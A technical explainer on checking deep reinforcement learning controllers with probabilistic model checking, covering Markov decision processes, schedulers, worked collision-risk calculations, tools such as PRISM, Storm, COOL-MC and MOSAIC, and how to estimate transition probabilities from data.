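# Verifying deep reinforcement learning controllers with probabilistic model checking and multi-objective total rewards

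## Learned controllers, Markov decision processes and model checking

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system with random behaviour is to do something, such as crash, finish a task or miss a deadline. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and specifies the event precisely, and a program computes its probability over every run the model allows. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the method back to the 1980s, when it was used mainly to prove randomised algorithms correct. Engineers have since applied it to network protocols, airbags, pacemakers and robots. A newer application is to controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning, which often perform well on average but have no guarantee on their worst-case behaviour. Several quantities usually matter at once in such systems, such as collision risk, travel time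 and comfort, and multi-objective versions of the method compute which combinations a design can achieve.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step *t*, the controller receives an observation *o*ₜ, picks an action *a*ₜ and collects a numerical reward *r*ₜ, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller so that it collects more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the action: *a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ), where π, the policy, is the rule that the network's weights encode. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which each attempt, or episode, begins from a starting situation, such as a parking layout or a road shape, and runs until the task is complete, something fails or time runs out. Training produces a learned controller, a function from observations to actions that is hard to read and was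 not written by hand.

The main example in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) is a highway-driving agent. Its network takes in the positions, speeds and headings of its own car and the cars nearby, and outputs acceleration and steering values. Traffic keeps moving during this process, but the lag is normally negligible. Occasionally, sensing, communication or computation takes much longer, and the network then acts on outdated information about the road or receives an observation unlike anything in its training. One remedy is to train the agent to drive slowly and brake early at all times, but this unnecessarily reduces speed and comfort on the great majority of steps, when nothing is late. Su and colleagues prefer to switch to a fallback controller, a conventional one that may be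 rule-based, when a delay grows too long.

### Why testing misses rare failures

Testing a learned controller by running it repeatedly and counting failures takes many episodes when failures are rare. If the controller fails with probability *p* per episode, the chance of seeing no failure in *N* independent episodes is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so a tester needs about 3/*p* episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid whose only task was to stay standing. A typical trained agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes, so a tester who ran 10,000 episodes would have had a 91% chance of seeing no falls. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall required more than 300,000 episodes, more than the training had used. When the same group used plain testing to look for the most reliable of 50 versions of the agent,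 36 never fell, and the results gave no basis for choosing among them.

Testers can find failures in far fewer episodes than random sampling needs. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict failures from records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, then ran the final agent only from starting positions with a high predicted risk. The typical number of episodes needed to find a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33. With a correction for the biased choice of starting positions, the same method also estimates the failure rate. It needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three at 95% confidence, while plain sampling needed 510,000. Xu and colleagues also train a model to predict how an episode would unfold from a given start, and run the simulator only on promising candidates. On parking, humanoid and driving tasks, their best combinations found 29%, 22% and 79% more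 new failures, respectively, than the strongest earlier method on the same simulator budget.

Testing may well be the better tool for finding bugs, but when it finds none, the controller may be safe or the search may have been poor. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes falsification, which looks for a counterexample and offers no guarantee if it finds none, from model checking, which explores all possible executions of a model. The guarantee from model checking covers only the behaviour that the model captures.

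### Single outputs and whole runs

Mature tools can prove properties of neural networks directly. Most are what *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls step-wise: they examine one evaluation of the network over a set of inputs. A typical property is that when a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, the network must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a given noise margin. The tool either searches for a reading that violates the property or computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole set. Because it needs no model of the robot's surroundings, the check takes comparatively little computation but covers only one decision. Each action changes what the controller observes next, and the survey notes that a policy can be robust at every time step and still reach an unsafe state through errors that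 build up over a long run. Ruling that out requires closed-loop checking, which analyses the network together with the system it controls.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that issues turn advisories for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a very large table of advisories by dynamic programming, then proposed a set of 45 neural networks to compress it. These networks became a standard benchmark for network verification, although they learned to imitate the table rather than learning by reinforcement. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports that earlier work had verified intuitive input-output properties on prototype networks, such as advising a strong right turn when the intruder approaches from the left, but notes that guaranteeing safety also requires including the aircraft's dynamics in the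 analysis.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the aircraft dynamics. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, divided all near-collisions into about 1.27 million cases, and traced each case backwards second by second to see whether an encounter that started out of range could lead to it. They found collisions within a minute, and these also occurred when they replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding. In one of them, the aircraft was already drawing clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back in.

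Random simulation rarely found the same fault. Batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their vertical separation was still closing. Bak and Tran also proved, in about 32 minutes, that no collision occurs when the aircraft's own speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers the system with rounded inputs, and they state that safety of the rounded system does not imply safety of the original one.

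Their question had a yes-or-no answer, which is not much use for a car whose computer occasionally lags, because a collision is possible with either the learned controller or the fallback. An engineer wants to know how probable a collision is, so the model has to contain probabilities.

### Markov decision processes and schedulers

A car trip, for example, can be reduced to four states: normal, delayed, finished and collision. The learned controller drives in the normal state. In the delayed state, the system can either keep the learned controller or switch to the fallback for that step.

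| State | Choice | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| normal | (only one) | normal 0.7, delayed 0.1, finished 0.2 |
| delayed | keep learned controller | collision 0.10, normal 0.90 |
| delayed | use fallback | collision 0.01, normal 0.99 |

The states finished and collision are final. The numbers are illustrative and keep the arithmetic easy. The table does not include the neural network itself, and only the figure 0.10 represents how the network copes with a delay. Any result below is exact for the table, but only as accurate for a real car as the table's figures are.

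*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) as having a finite set of states *S* with an initial state *s*₀, a finite set of choices, a function **P** that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and each choice available in it, and labels such as "collision" that mark the states of interest. At each step, a choice is made, and then the next state is drawn at random from the distribution for that state and choice. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the choice, not on how the system got there.

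A scheduler is a rule that settles the choices. It maps each finite history of the system to a probability distribution over the choices available in the current state, so it may use memory and randomness. Schedulers are also called adversaries, strategies or policies, though the last name is easily confused with the policy of the neural network. The schedulers "always keep the learned controller" and "always use the fallback" are memoryless, since they depend only on the current state, and deterministic, since they never choose randomly. "Keep the learned controller at the first delay and use the fallback at every later one" needs memory, while "toss a fair coin at each delay" needs randomness.

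Once a scheduler has settled every choice in an MDP, the result is its induced Markov chain, in which each state has one distribution over next states. This chain has the same states as the MDP if the scheduler is memoryless, but a scheduler with memory makes it larger. For example, under "keep at the first delay, then fall back", the chain has to record whether a delay has already happened, so normal and delayed each split into two versions. Probabilities of events are only defined on an induced chain, so the probability of a collision must be calculated for a specific scheduler or as the largest or smallest value over all schedulers.

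### The collision probability, by hand and by iteration

The basic quantity in this field is the reachability probability, the probability that a run from a given state ever enters a given set of target states. Let *x* be the probability of an eventual collision from normal and *y* the same from delayed. It is 1 from collision and 0 from finished. If the system always keeps the learned controller, then averaging over the next step gives two equations:

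*x* = 0.7*x* + 0.1*y* + 0.2 · 0

*y* = 0.10 · 1 + 0.90*x*

The first equation simplifies to 0.3*x* = 0.1*y*, so *y* = 3*x*. Substituting this into the second gives 3*x* = 0.10 + 0.90*x*, so 2.1*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 1/21, about 4.8%. With the fallback, the second equation becomes *y* = 0.01 + 0.99*x*. Substituting *y* = 3*x* again gives 2.01*x* = 0.01, so *x* = 1/201, about 0.5%.

The fallback reduces the risk at each delay by a factor of ten but the risk over the whole trip by a factor of only about 9.6, because a car that survives a delay drives on and may meet another. A trip contains on average 10/21 delays under the learned controller and 100/201 under the fallback. Multiplying these by the risk per delay, 0.10 and 0.01, gives trip risks of 1/21 and 1/201. A step-wise analysis could supply at most the risk per delay, because the number of delays depends on the loop.

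The two schedulers with memory or coins land in between. Keeping the learned controller at the first delay only gives a collision probability of 7/201, or 3.5%, and tossing a fair coin each time gives 11/411, or 2.7%. No scheduler, however elaborate, gets outside the range from 1/201 to 1/21. This follows from a general theorem: in a finite MDP some memoryless deterministic scheduler attains the maximum reachability probability, as Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, recall, and the same is true of the minimum. Here there are just two such schedulers to try. A model with 30 two-way choices would already have over a billion, so tools do not try them one at a time. They put the choice inside the equation. For the maximum probability, each state *s* that is neither a target nor cut off from the targets satisfies

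*x*(*s*) = max over choices *a* of Σ **P**(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *x*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the next states *s*′. This is a Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, who introduced MDPs in 1957. In the example the line for delayed reads *y* = max(0.10 + 0.90*x*, 0.01 + 0.99*x*), and the first term is the larger one whenever *x* is below 1. For the minimum probability, "min" replaces "max" and the fallback wins.

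Value iteration solves these equations by starting with 1 for the target states and 0 for all others. It then repeatedly substitutes the current values into the right-hand sides to get new ones, until the values hardly change. The calculation for the maximum collision probability follows.

| Round | From normal | From delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.109 |
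| 10 | 0.0406 | 0.1350 |
| 20 | 0.0468 | 0.1419 |
| exact | 1/21 ≈ 0.0476 | 1/7 ≈ 0.1429 |

In the third round, for instance, the value is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.017 for normal and 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109 for delayed. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* that the values after *n* rounds are the probabilities of reaching the target within *n* steps. The value for normal is therefore still zero after one round, because a car in the normal state needs at least two steps to crash, and the values approach the answer from below. Stopping when they hardly change is convenient but does not by itself guarantee that they are close to the exact solution. Linear programming can solve the same equations exactly, but it scales less well to large models.

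### What a model checker takes in and returns

A probabilistic model checker automates all of this. PRISM and Storm are two of the mature general-purpose tools that Kwiatkowska and colleagues list. The user supplies a model and a property. In PRISM's modelling language, which Storm also reads, the delay example takes a few lines:

```
mdp
module car
  // 0 normal, 1 delayed, 2 finished, 3 collision
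  s : [0..3] init 0;
  []         s=0  -> 0.7:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=1) + 0.2:(s'=2);
  [keep]     s=1  -> 0.10:(s'=3) + 0.90:(s'=0);
  [fallback] s=1  -> 0.01:(s'=3) + 0.99:(s'=0);
  []         s>=2 -> true;
endmodule
```

Each line gives a condition on the current state and, after the arrow, the possible next states with their probabilities. Two lines apply when the car is delayed, which is how the language expresses a choice. The property `Pmax=? [ F s=3 ]` evaluates to the largest probability, over all schedulers, of eventually reaching state 3, which is 1/21 up to numerical precision. With `Pmin=?`, it evaluates to the smallest, 1/201.

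Volk and colleagues divide the work into stages. The tool first expands the description into an explicit list of states and transitions, which can be far longer than the description. Their tutorial's running example, a children's board game about picking fruit before a raven arrives, has around 22,500 states. The tool then simplifies the model and solves the equations. It returns a number, or a yes or no if the property contains a threshold. On request, it also returns a scheduler that attains the optimum.

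Storm and PRISM are both under active development. Storm's developers released version 1.13.0 in May 2026, and PRISM 4.11 followed in October. The PRISM release includes full support for total rewards, which are expected sums of costs or gains over a run.

### Every scheduler or some scheduler

A threshold on an MDP can apply to every scheduler or to at least one. In the example, the minimum collision probability over all schedulers is 0.5% and the maximum is 4.8%. The probability is therefore at most 5% for every scheduler, and at most 1% for some schedulers but not all. Which kind of statement an engineer needs depends on who makes the choices in the model.

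If the choices represent things outside the designer's control, such as other drivers' actions or details the model leaves open, the requirement must hold for every scheduler, and the relevant value is the maximum risk. This is verification in the usual sense. If the choices are the designer's own, one good scheduler is enough. The minimum risk is the lowest achievable, and the scheduler that achieves it is a design. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a clear shift towards this second use in robotics, where engineers now derive controllers from a specification as well as checking finished ones.

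Mixing the two kinds of choice in one MDP is an easy mistake. Suppose the car's model also had a choice for whether the driver ahead brakes. Asking for some scheduler with low risk would then let the designer pick the other driver's behaviour too, and the result would be far too optimistic. Stochastic games, which assign different choices to different players, can represent such cases. Su and colleagues instead separate the branches that the running system will resolve itself from the choices that the designer must make when they build the model.

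In the delay example, the only choice is the designer's, and the best scheduler for safety uses the fallback at every delay. This answer is easy to reach because the model has no penalty for using the fallback. On a real road, the penalty may be large. Su and colleagues warn that always triggering a simple, safe controller can severely degrade performance. Weighing that loss against the lower risk requires a model that also adds up performance losses along the way.

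## Building a finite model from a trained network

The delay example reduced the neural network to a single number, the 0.10 chance of a collision when its data arrive late. A more faithful model contains the network's decision in each situation. If the environment is already a finite MDP, a program can run the network in every reachable state and record the action it picks. If positions and speeds vary continuously, there are infinitely many states, so the program has to work out the network's decisions over whole regions of states. Engineers can also estimate a model from observed runs without using the network's weights, but the result then includes sampling error.

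### Running the network in every reachable state

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, presented a tool of the same name that connects reinforcement learning to Storm. The user describes the environment as an MDP in the PRISM language, where each choice is an action that the controller could take, such as moving left or refuelling. A state is a list of whole numbers, such as a taxi's coordinates and fuel level, and the network takes these numbers as its input. The tool then builds the induced Markov chain as follows:

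1. Put the initial state on a list of states to explore.
2. Take a state off the list, feed it to the network and read off the chosen action.
3. Look up that action in the MDP and add its possible next states to the chain, with their probabilities. Ignore all other actions.
4. Put any next state that is new on the list, and go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

Storm computes the required probability on the finished chain. Because the tool only evaluates the network and never analyses its weights, the method works for a network of any size or design, and the answer is exact for the MDP up to a small numerical error. Gross (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that when the network picks an action that the MDP does not allow in that state, the tool substitutes the first allowed action in alphabetical order. The result therefore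 applies to the network together with this rule, and a deployed system would need the same rule.

Ignoring the other actions can shrink the model a great deal, as the sizes that Gross and colleagues report show.

| Environment | States in full MDP | Transitions in full MDP | States in chain | Transitions in chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 152 | 14 | 34 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 |
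| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 |

The trained taxi keeps to a few routes, so its chain has 34 times fewer states than the full model. In collision avoidance, an agent dodges two moving obstacles, and nearly every arrangement of the three remains possible whatever the agent does, so most of the saving is in transitions. On a laptop with 8 GB, Storm still ran out of memory on the full model, but the chain fitted. Building the chain took 52 minutes and checking it took under 4. On a 12 × 12 grid, building a chain of three million states took 110 minutes, and the check then failed.

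On the frozen lake, an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a frisbee and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The trained network fell into the water with probability 0.18. Gross later computed that no controller can reach the frisbee with probability above 0.822, so almost all of the risk comes from the ice. Testing the network alone could have estimated the 0.18, but computing the best achievable value requires the MDP.

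### Networks that act at random

Many training algorithms produce a network that outputs a probability for each action and then draws one at random. The original tool handled such a network by always following its most probable action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, keep every action that has a probability above zero. They first build the part of the MDP that these actions can reach, and then average over the actions to get the transition probabilities of the chain:

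**P**′(*s*, *s*′) = Σ π(*a* | *s*) · **P**(*s*, *a*, *s*′),

where the sum runs over the actions *a* and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network picks *a* in state *s*. In their worked example, the network picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain neighbouring state with probability 0.2. The chain moves there with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

They compared this construction with two simpler ones on three small games. One follows only the most probable action. The other leaves out the network and computes the maximum probability over all possible controllers. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall. Avoidance is a grid with two moving obstacles. The table gives the computed probability, with the number of states in brackets.

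| Event | Most probable action only | Actual random policy | All controllers, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the far side | 0.70 (123) | 0.70 (496) | 1.0 (496) |
| Crazy Climber: any collision | 0.0 (8,192) | 1.0 (40,960) | 1.0 (40,960) |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 0.84 (625) | 0.84 (15,625) | 1.0 (15,625) |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gives a collision probability of 0 for a controller that is certain to collide. This is probably because the event has no time limit, so a small chance of a bad move at each step can add up to certainty. The shortcut's result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true probability, even though it was correct in the other two games.

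The exact construction reached as many states as the full MDP in all three games, so the large reduction in states in the taxi example depends on a network that picks one action per state. It was also much slower than checking the full MDP, taking 1,325 seconds on Avoidance compared with 2. Nearly all of this time went into building the model, which requires a call to the network in every state.

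### A network that is right almost everywhere

The check works on anything that maps a state to an action. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models that choose actions one state at a time, and a second paper titled *COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to the maintenance of a network of bridges. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) also uses the chain to explain a policy, by removing one input of the network at a time and recomputing the patient's probability of survival.

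Gross used the check on small, untrained networks. Two large language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote the weights directly from a description of the task. In all 18 runs on three environments, the first network the model wrote achieved the best possible probability of completing the task.

Under a harder requirement, the taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then received a list of its errors and corrected most of them, which raised the figure to 98.4%, but the new network met the requirement with probability 0. These percentages count every state equally, including those that the taxi never visits. A wrong action in a state that every run passes through is enough to make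 them all fail, and only the chain shows which states those are. After one round of feedback from Storm, the language model produced a network that again met the requirement with probability 1.

Gross also took six networks that complete two jobs with certainty and checked them on three jobs. Four completed all three with certainty, and two did so with probability 0. The two-job model ends when the second job does, so it contains none of the states in which those two networks fail.

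The method works only if the network acts on the current state alone and the states and actions are discrete.

### Dividing a continuous space into regions

A pole's angle or a car's speed can take any value in a range. An engineer could round the values to a grid and use COOL-MC, but the result would cover only the rounded system, as with Bak and Tran's proof for the aircraft networks. MOSAIC, the method Bacci and Parker present in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), covers the unrounded states. It produces a sound bound, a number that the true failure probability of the modelled system cannot exceed.

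The model of the system has three parts. The network picks an action π(*s*) in each state *s*. A known function *E*(*s*, *a*) gives the state one time step later if action *a* takes effect. A fault model, the only source of randomness, gives the probability that a command goes wrong. For example, a "sticky" action runs twice in one step with probability 0.2 and once with probability 0.8.

The probability of failure within *k* steps is easy to compute for a single starting state. Each step has two outcomes under the sticky fault, so seven steps give at most 2⁷ = 128 runs. But the controller may start in any of infinitely many states, so MOSAIC works with boxes of states. A box sets a range for each variable, such as an angle between 0.1 and 0.2 and an angular velocity between −0.5 and 0.

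MOSAIC first uses a form of branch and bound to find which action the network picks in each part of a box. For each action *a*, it adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network picks *a* and positive where it does not. It then computes lower and upper bounds on this output over the box. The network picks *a* everywhere in the box if the upper bound is below zero, and nowhere in the box if the lower bound is above zero. If zero lies between the bounds, MOSAIC halves the box along its longest side and repeats the check on each half, down to a set precision.

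The bounds come from tracing ranges of values through the network's units, each of which computes *y* = max(0, *x*). If a unit's input has the same sign throughout the box, the unit is linear there and adds no error. Otherwise, with *l* and *u* as the smallest and largest input, the algorithm uses only the constraints

*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *x* and *y* ≤ *u*(*x* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

For instance, if *l* = −1 and *u* = 3, these constraints allow an input of 0 to produce any output from 0 to 0.75, although the true output is 0. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. Halving the box narrows the input ranges, so more units have inputs of a single sign.

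MOSAIC next builds an MDP whose states are boxes. Each piece of a box on which the network picks a single action becomes one choice in that state. The fault model supplies the probabilities, and interval arithmetic gives a new box that contains every point the piece can move to. The construction starts from the boxes that cover the starting states and continues for *k* steps. It stops early at any box that contains a failure state and counts the whole box as failed. PRISM then computes the maximum probability of failure over all schedulers.

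In the last stage, refinement, MOSAIC splits the starting boxes whose failure bound is above the required threshold, rebuilds the model from the smaller boxes and solves it again. It repeats this until every bound is below the threshold or the boxes reach a minimum size.

### Why the result is an upper bound, and when it is useless

A trolley stands *x* metres from the edge of a platform. Within 1 metre of the edge, the platform slopes, and a trolley that isn't pushed falls off in the next step. Beyond 1 metre, the trolley stays where it is. The network outputs "push" when *x* is below 1 and "do nothing" otherwise. A push fails with probability 0.2, in which case the trolley falls. Otherwise, it moves the trolley 0.6 metres away from the edge.

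The trolley's true risk of falling depends on how far from the edge it starts. If it starts between 0.4 and 1 metre from the edge, it needs one push and falls with probability 0.2. If it starts closer than 0.4 metres, it needs two pushes and falls with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If it starts more than 1 metre away, it never falls.

We now divide the platform into two fixed regions, "near" for *x* from 0 to 1 and "far" for *x* from 1 to 2. A successful push from the near region ends between 0.6 and 1.6 metres, a range that overlaps both regions. The model does not record where in the near region the trolley stood, so it must include both regions as possible outcomes.

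| Region | Choice | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| near | land near | fall 0.2, near 0.8 |
| near | land far | fall 0.2, far 0.8 |
| far | (only one) | far 1 |

Every real starting point corresponds to some scheduler. For a trolley at 0.3 metres, that scheduler chooses "land near" after the first push and "land far" after the second, which gives the correct risk of 0.36. The maximum risk over all schedulers is at least this high, so it is an upper bound on the real risk. Bacci and Parker prove the general result in the same way. They take the scheduler that always picks the piece containing the real state, and show by induction on the number of steps that its failure probability is at least the real one.

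The maximum also includes schedulers that no real trolley could follow. The worst one chooses "land near" every time, although two successful pushes always carry the trolley clear of the slope. Under this scheduler, the risk of a fall within *k* steps is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 0.36 for two steps and 0.79 for seven, and approaches 1 as *k* grows. The trolley's true risk never exceeds 0.36. A bound close to 1 is correct, but it would also be correct for a very dangerous controller, so an engineer cannot use it to decide whether to accept this one.

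Splitting the near region at 0.4 metres removes the problem. A successful push from the part below 0.4 ends between 0.6 and 1, inside the other part, and one from the other part ends in the far region. No choices remain, and the model gives the exact risks of 0.36, 0.2 and 0. One cut is enough here because the example has one variable and the right place to cut is obvious. With four variables, halving every range turns one box into 16.

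MOSAIC loses less precision than the fixed regions because every successor gets its own box. After one push from the near region, the box runs from 0.6 to 1.6 metres, and the part that still needs a push needs only one. The bound for the whole near region would be 0.36, which is exact for the closest starting points and too high for the others.

### Results on a pendulum and a cartpole

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard control tasks. In the pendulum task, the controller pushes a pole left or right to keep it upright, and the state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the cartpole task, the pole stands on a moving cart, whose position and speed add two more variables. Each network had three layers of 64 units and was trained for 6,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Actions were sticky with probability 0.2 in both tasks.

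| | Pendulum | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Longest horizon | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| States in the MDP | about 160,000, rising to 225,000 after 50 refinements | up to about 75,000 |
| Run time | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |

They report failure bounds for each region of starting states, since the risk depends heavily on the starting position. For the pendulum, one side of the range of starting states had a bound of exactly zero, so no combination of sticky actions leads to a failure from there within seven steps. Refinement enlarged this safe area and lowered the bounds in many other regions. For the cartpole, large parts of the starting space had bounds close to zero.

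Testing could not establish a bound of zero over a continuous range of starting states. The weak point is the horizon of seven steps, which is less than 1% of the longest training episode. A controller can be safe for seven steps while drifting towards a fall at the twentieth. MOSAIC also gives no lower bounds, so a high upper bound in some region may reflect a real danger or boxes that are too large. Bacci and Parker name lower bounds and longer horizons as future work.

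### Interval probabilities for random policies

MOSAIC requires a network that always picks the same action in the same state. If the network samples its actions instead, their probabilities usually vary from state to state, and no finite number of boxes can make them constant within each box. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the method to this case by replacing each probability with a range that covers its values across the whole region, which makes the model an interval MDP.

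Suppose the trolley's network orders a push with a probability *q* that varies between 0.7 and 0.9 across the near region. A trolley there avoids a fall only if the network orders a push and the push works, so the risk per step is 1 − 0.8*q*, which lies between 0.28 and 0.44. The upper bound on failure uses the worst value in every range and the worst choice in every state. In a smaller region where *q* varies only between 0.88 and 0.90, the risk per step lies between 0.28 and 0.296. The refinement therefore splits regions where the action probabilities vary widely.

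Bacci and Parker find the ranges using mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method that can represent each unit of the network as a switch between its two linear pieces. The last function in the network, the softmax, turns the network's outputs into probabilities. It is not linear, so they need further bounds for it.

The shape of the regions can matter as much as their size. On a bouncing-ball task, rectangular regions gave a failure bound of 0.63, while octagonal regions, which also limit the sums and differences of pairs of variables, gave 0.0. The 0.63 was therefore due entirely to the use of rectangles, and an engineer who had tried only those might have rejected a safe controller. On a pendulum, the method gave a failure bound of 0.057, but over only six steps.

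Gross and Spieker object that region methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and units. Their Crazy Climber network had two layers of 1,024 units, far more than the pendulum controller, and its size did not affect the number of states. However, they could use this network only because the game was already finite. A physical system with continuous states needs a finite model first, and the region methods build one with a proof that the bound still holds.

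### What a choice in the model stands for

A model checker treats the choices in these MDPs alike, but they have different meanings. In COOL-MC's input, a choice is an action that the controller could take. The trained network determines which action is taken, so the tool should use that action rather than assume the best or worst case. If the choices are left open, the result describes the game and not the trained network. In Gross and Spieker's comparison, for example, the maximum over all controllers was 1.0 for every event.

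In Bacci and Parker's MDP, a choice represents uncertainty about where in the box the system is. A guarantee has to hold wherever it is, so the analysis should assume the worst case for these choices. The same kind of choice arises when Gross and colleagues model a taxi without an exact fuel sensor. They group several fuel levels together and keep every action that the network would pick at any of them. Storm then computes a best and a worst case, but only the worst case matters for guaranteeing safety.

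A choice in the model can also represent a decision left to the designer, which should be settled by the best case, as in the delay example. Settling such decisions in the same way as choices that represent ignorance gives wrong answers. Suppose the trolley's designer can replace the learned controller with a winch, which in one step either drags the trolley clear or, with probability 0.3, lets it fall. In the coarse two-region model, the learned controller's risk over seven steps lies between 0.2 and 0.79. Using the worst case for every choice gives 0.79, because it assumes the designer picks the worse device. Using the best case for every choice gives 0.2 and favours the learned controller, even though its actual risk at 0.3 metres from the edge is 0.36. The correct method is to find the worst case over positions for each device and then choose the better device, which is the winch, with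 a guaranteed risk of 0.3. Refining the model to separate positions below 0.4 metres from the rest would improve the design, because the winch is better below 0.4 metres and the learned controller is better above it.

Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010) turned this separation into a general method in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*. They model the abstraction as a stochastic game in which one player makes the original MDP's choices and the other makes those introduced by the abstraction. Solving the game gives lower and upper bounds on both the minimum and maximum probabilities. If the minimum is close to 0 and the maximum close to 1, a model that merges the two kinds of choice can give only the range from 0 to 1, even when the abstraction is very precise. Storm includes a version of this method, and *The Probabilistic Model Checker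 Storm* (2020) describes the bounds from merged choices as very loose. Bacci and Parker do not need a game because the network has fixed every action and their model contains no design decisions, so the only choices left are those introduced by the abstraction.

Su and colleagues keep the designer's decisions as choices, but where their model of the highway car leaves out a detail, such as exactly how late an observation is, they assign a probability to each possibility instead of assuming the worst. This avoids the overly pessimistic results that large regions give and keeps the model small enough to cover a whole drive. However, the computed risk is no longer an upper bound on the real risk, because it can be too low if the assigned probabilities are wrong.

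## Estimating transition probabilities from system data

The delay example used a made-up probability of 0.01 that each use of the fallback ends in a collision. A real project has to estimate this probability. Su and colleagues use two simple methods to estimate the probabilities in their switch model. For delays, they assume a probability distribution and calculate how often a delay exceeds a threshold. For other conditions, such as whether the fallback can hand control back, they run a simulation and count how often they hold. A third method, Bayesian updating, combines new data with an earlier estimate.

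### Assuming a distribution

If the delay *T* has density *f*, the probability that it exceeds a threshold *t* is the area under the density beyond *t*:

P(*T* > *t*) = ∫ₜ^∞ *f*(*u*) d*u*.

A single distribution gives this probability for every threshold, so an engineer can compare switching at 50 ms with switching at 200 ms without taking new measurements. However, the result depends heavily on the shape of the tail, where measurements are scarce. For example, an exponential distribution with a mean delay of 20 ms has P(*T* > *t*) = e^(−*t*/20), while a Pareto distribution with the same mean and a minimum of 10 ms has P(*T* > *t*) = (10/*t*)².

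| Threshold | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.082 | 0.040 |
| 100 ms | 0.0067 | 0.010 |
| 200 ms | 0.000045 | 0.0025 |

The two differ by a factor of 2 at 50 ms and 55 at 200 ms. Su and colleagues expect delays to have a long tail, so an exponential fit would probably make the longest delays look far too rare.

Using the same probability at every step also assumes that delays are independent. A congested network may delay many messages in a row, in which case the model needs a separate "congested" state with its own delay probability.

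### Counting transitions

The simplest estimate from data divides the number of times a transition occurred by the number of times it could have occurred:

p̂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *n*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) / *n*(*s*, *a*),

where *n*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the system made choice *a* in state *s*, and *n*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) counts how often *s*′ came next. This is the maximum likelihood estimate. It treats every visit to a state as an independent draw from the same distribution, however the system got there.

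A transition that never occurred in the data gets probability zero, which removes it from the model. Rarer transitions take more visits to observe. If every real transition has probability at least *p*min, *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) requires *n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − *p*min) visits to one state under one choice, where δ is the acceptable chance of missing a particular transition. For *p*min = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,000 visits. Without a known *p*min or a list of the possible transitions, no amount of data is enough to rule out a missing transition.

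The counts also depend on the policy that produced them because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy affects the distribution of states the system visits. This matters when one state of the model stands for many situations. Suppose the fallback's collision probability after a delay is 0.04 in dense traffic and 0.0025 in light traffic. If a fifth of the logged delays happened in dense traffic, the estimate from the counts is about 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.01. If a retrained network overtakes more, half of its delays might happen in dense traffic, which would raise the estimate to about 0.021 even though the fallback has not changed. The engineers would have to count again or split the state by traffic density.

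### A robot reduced to five risk levels

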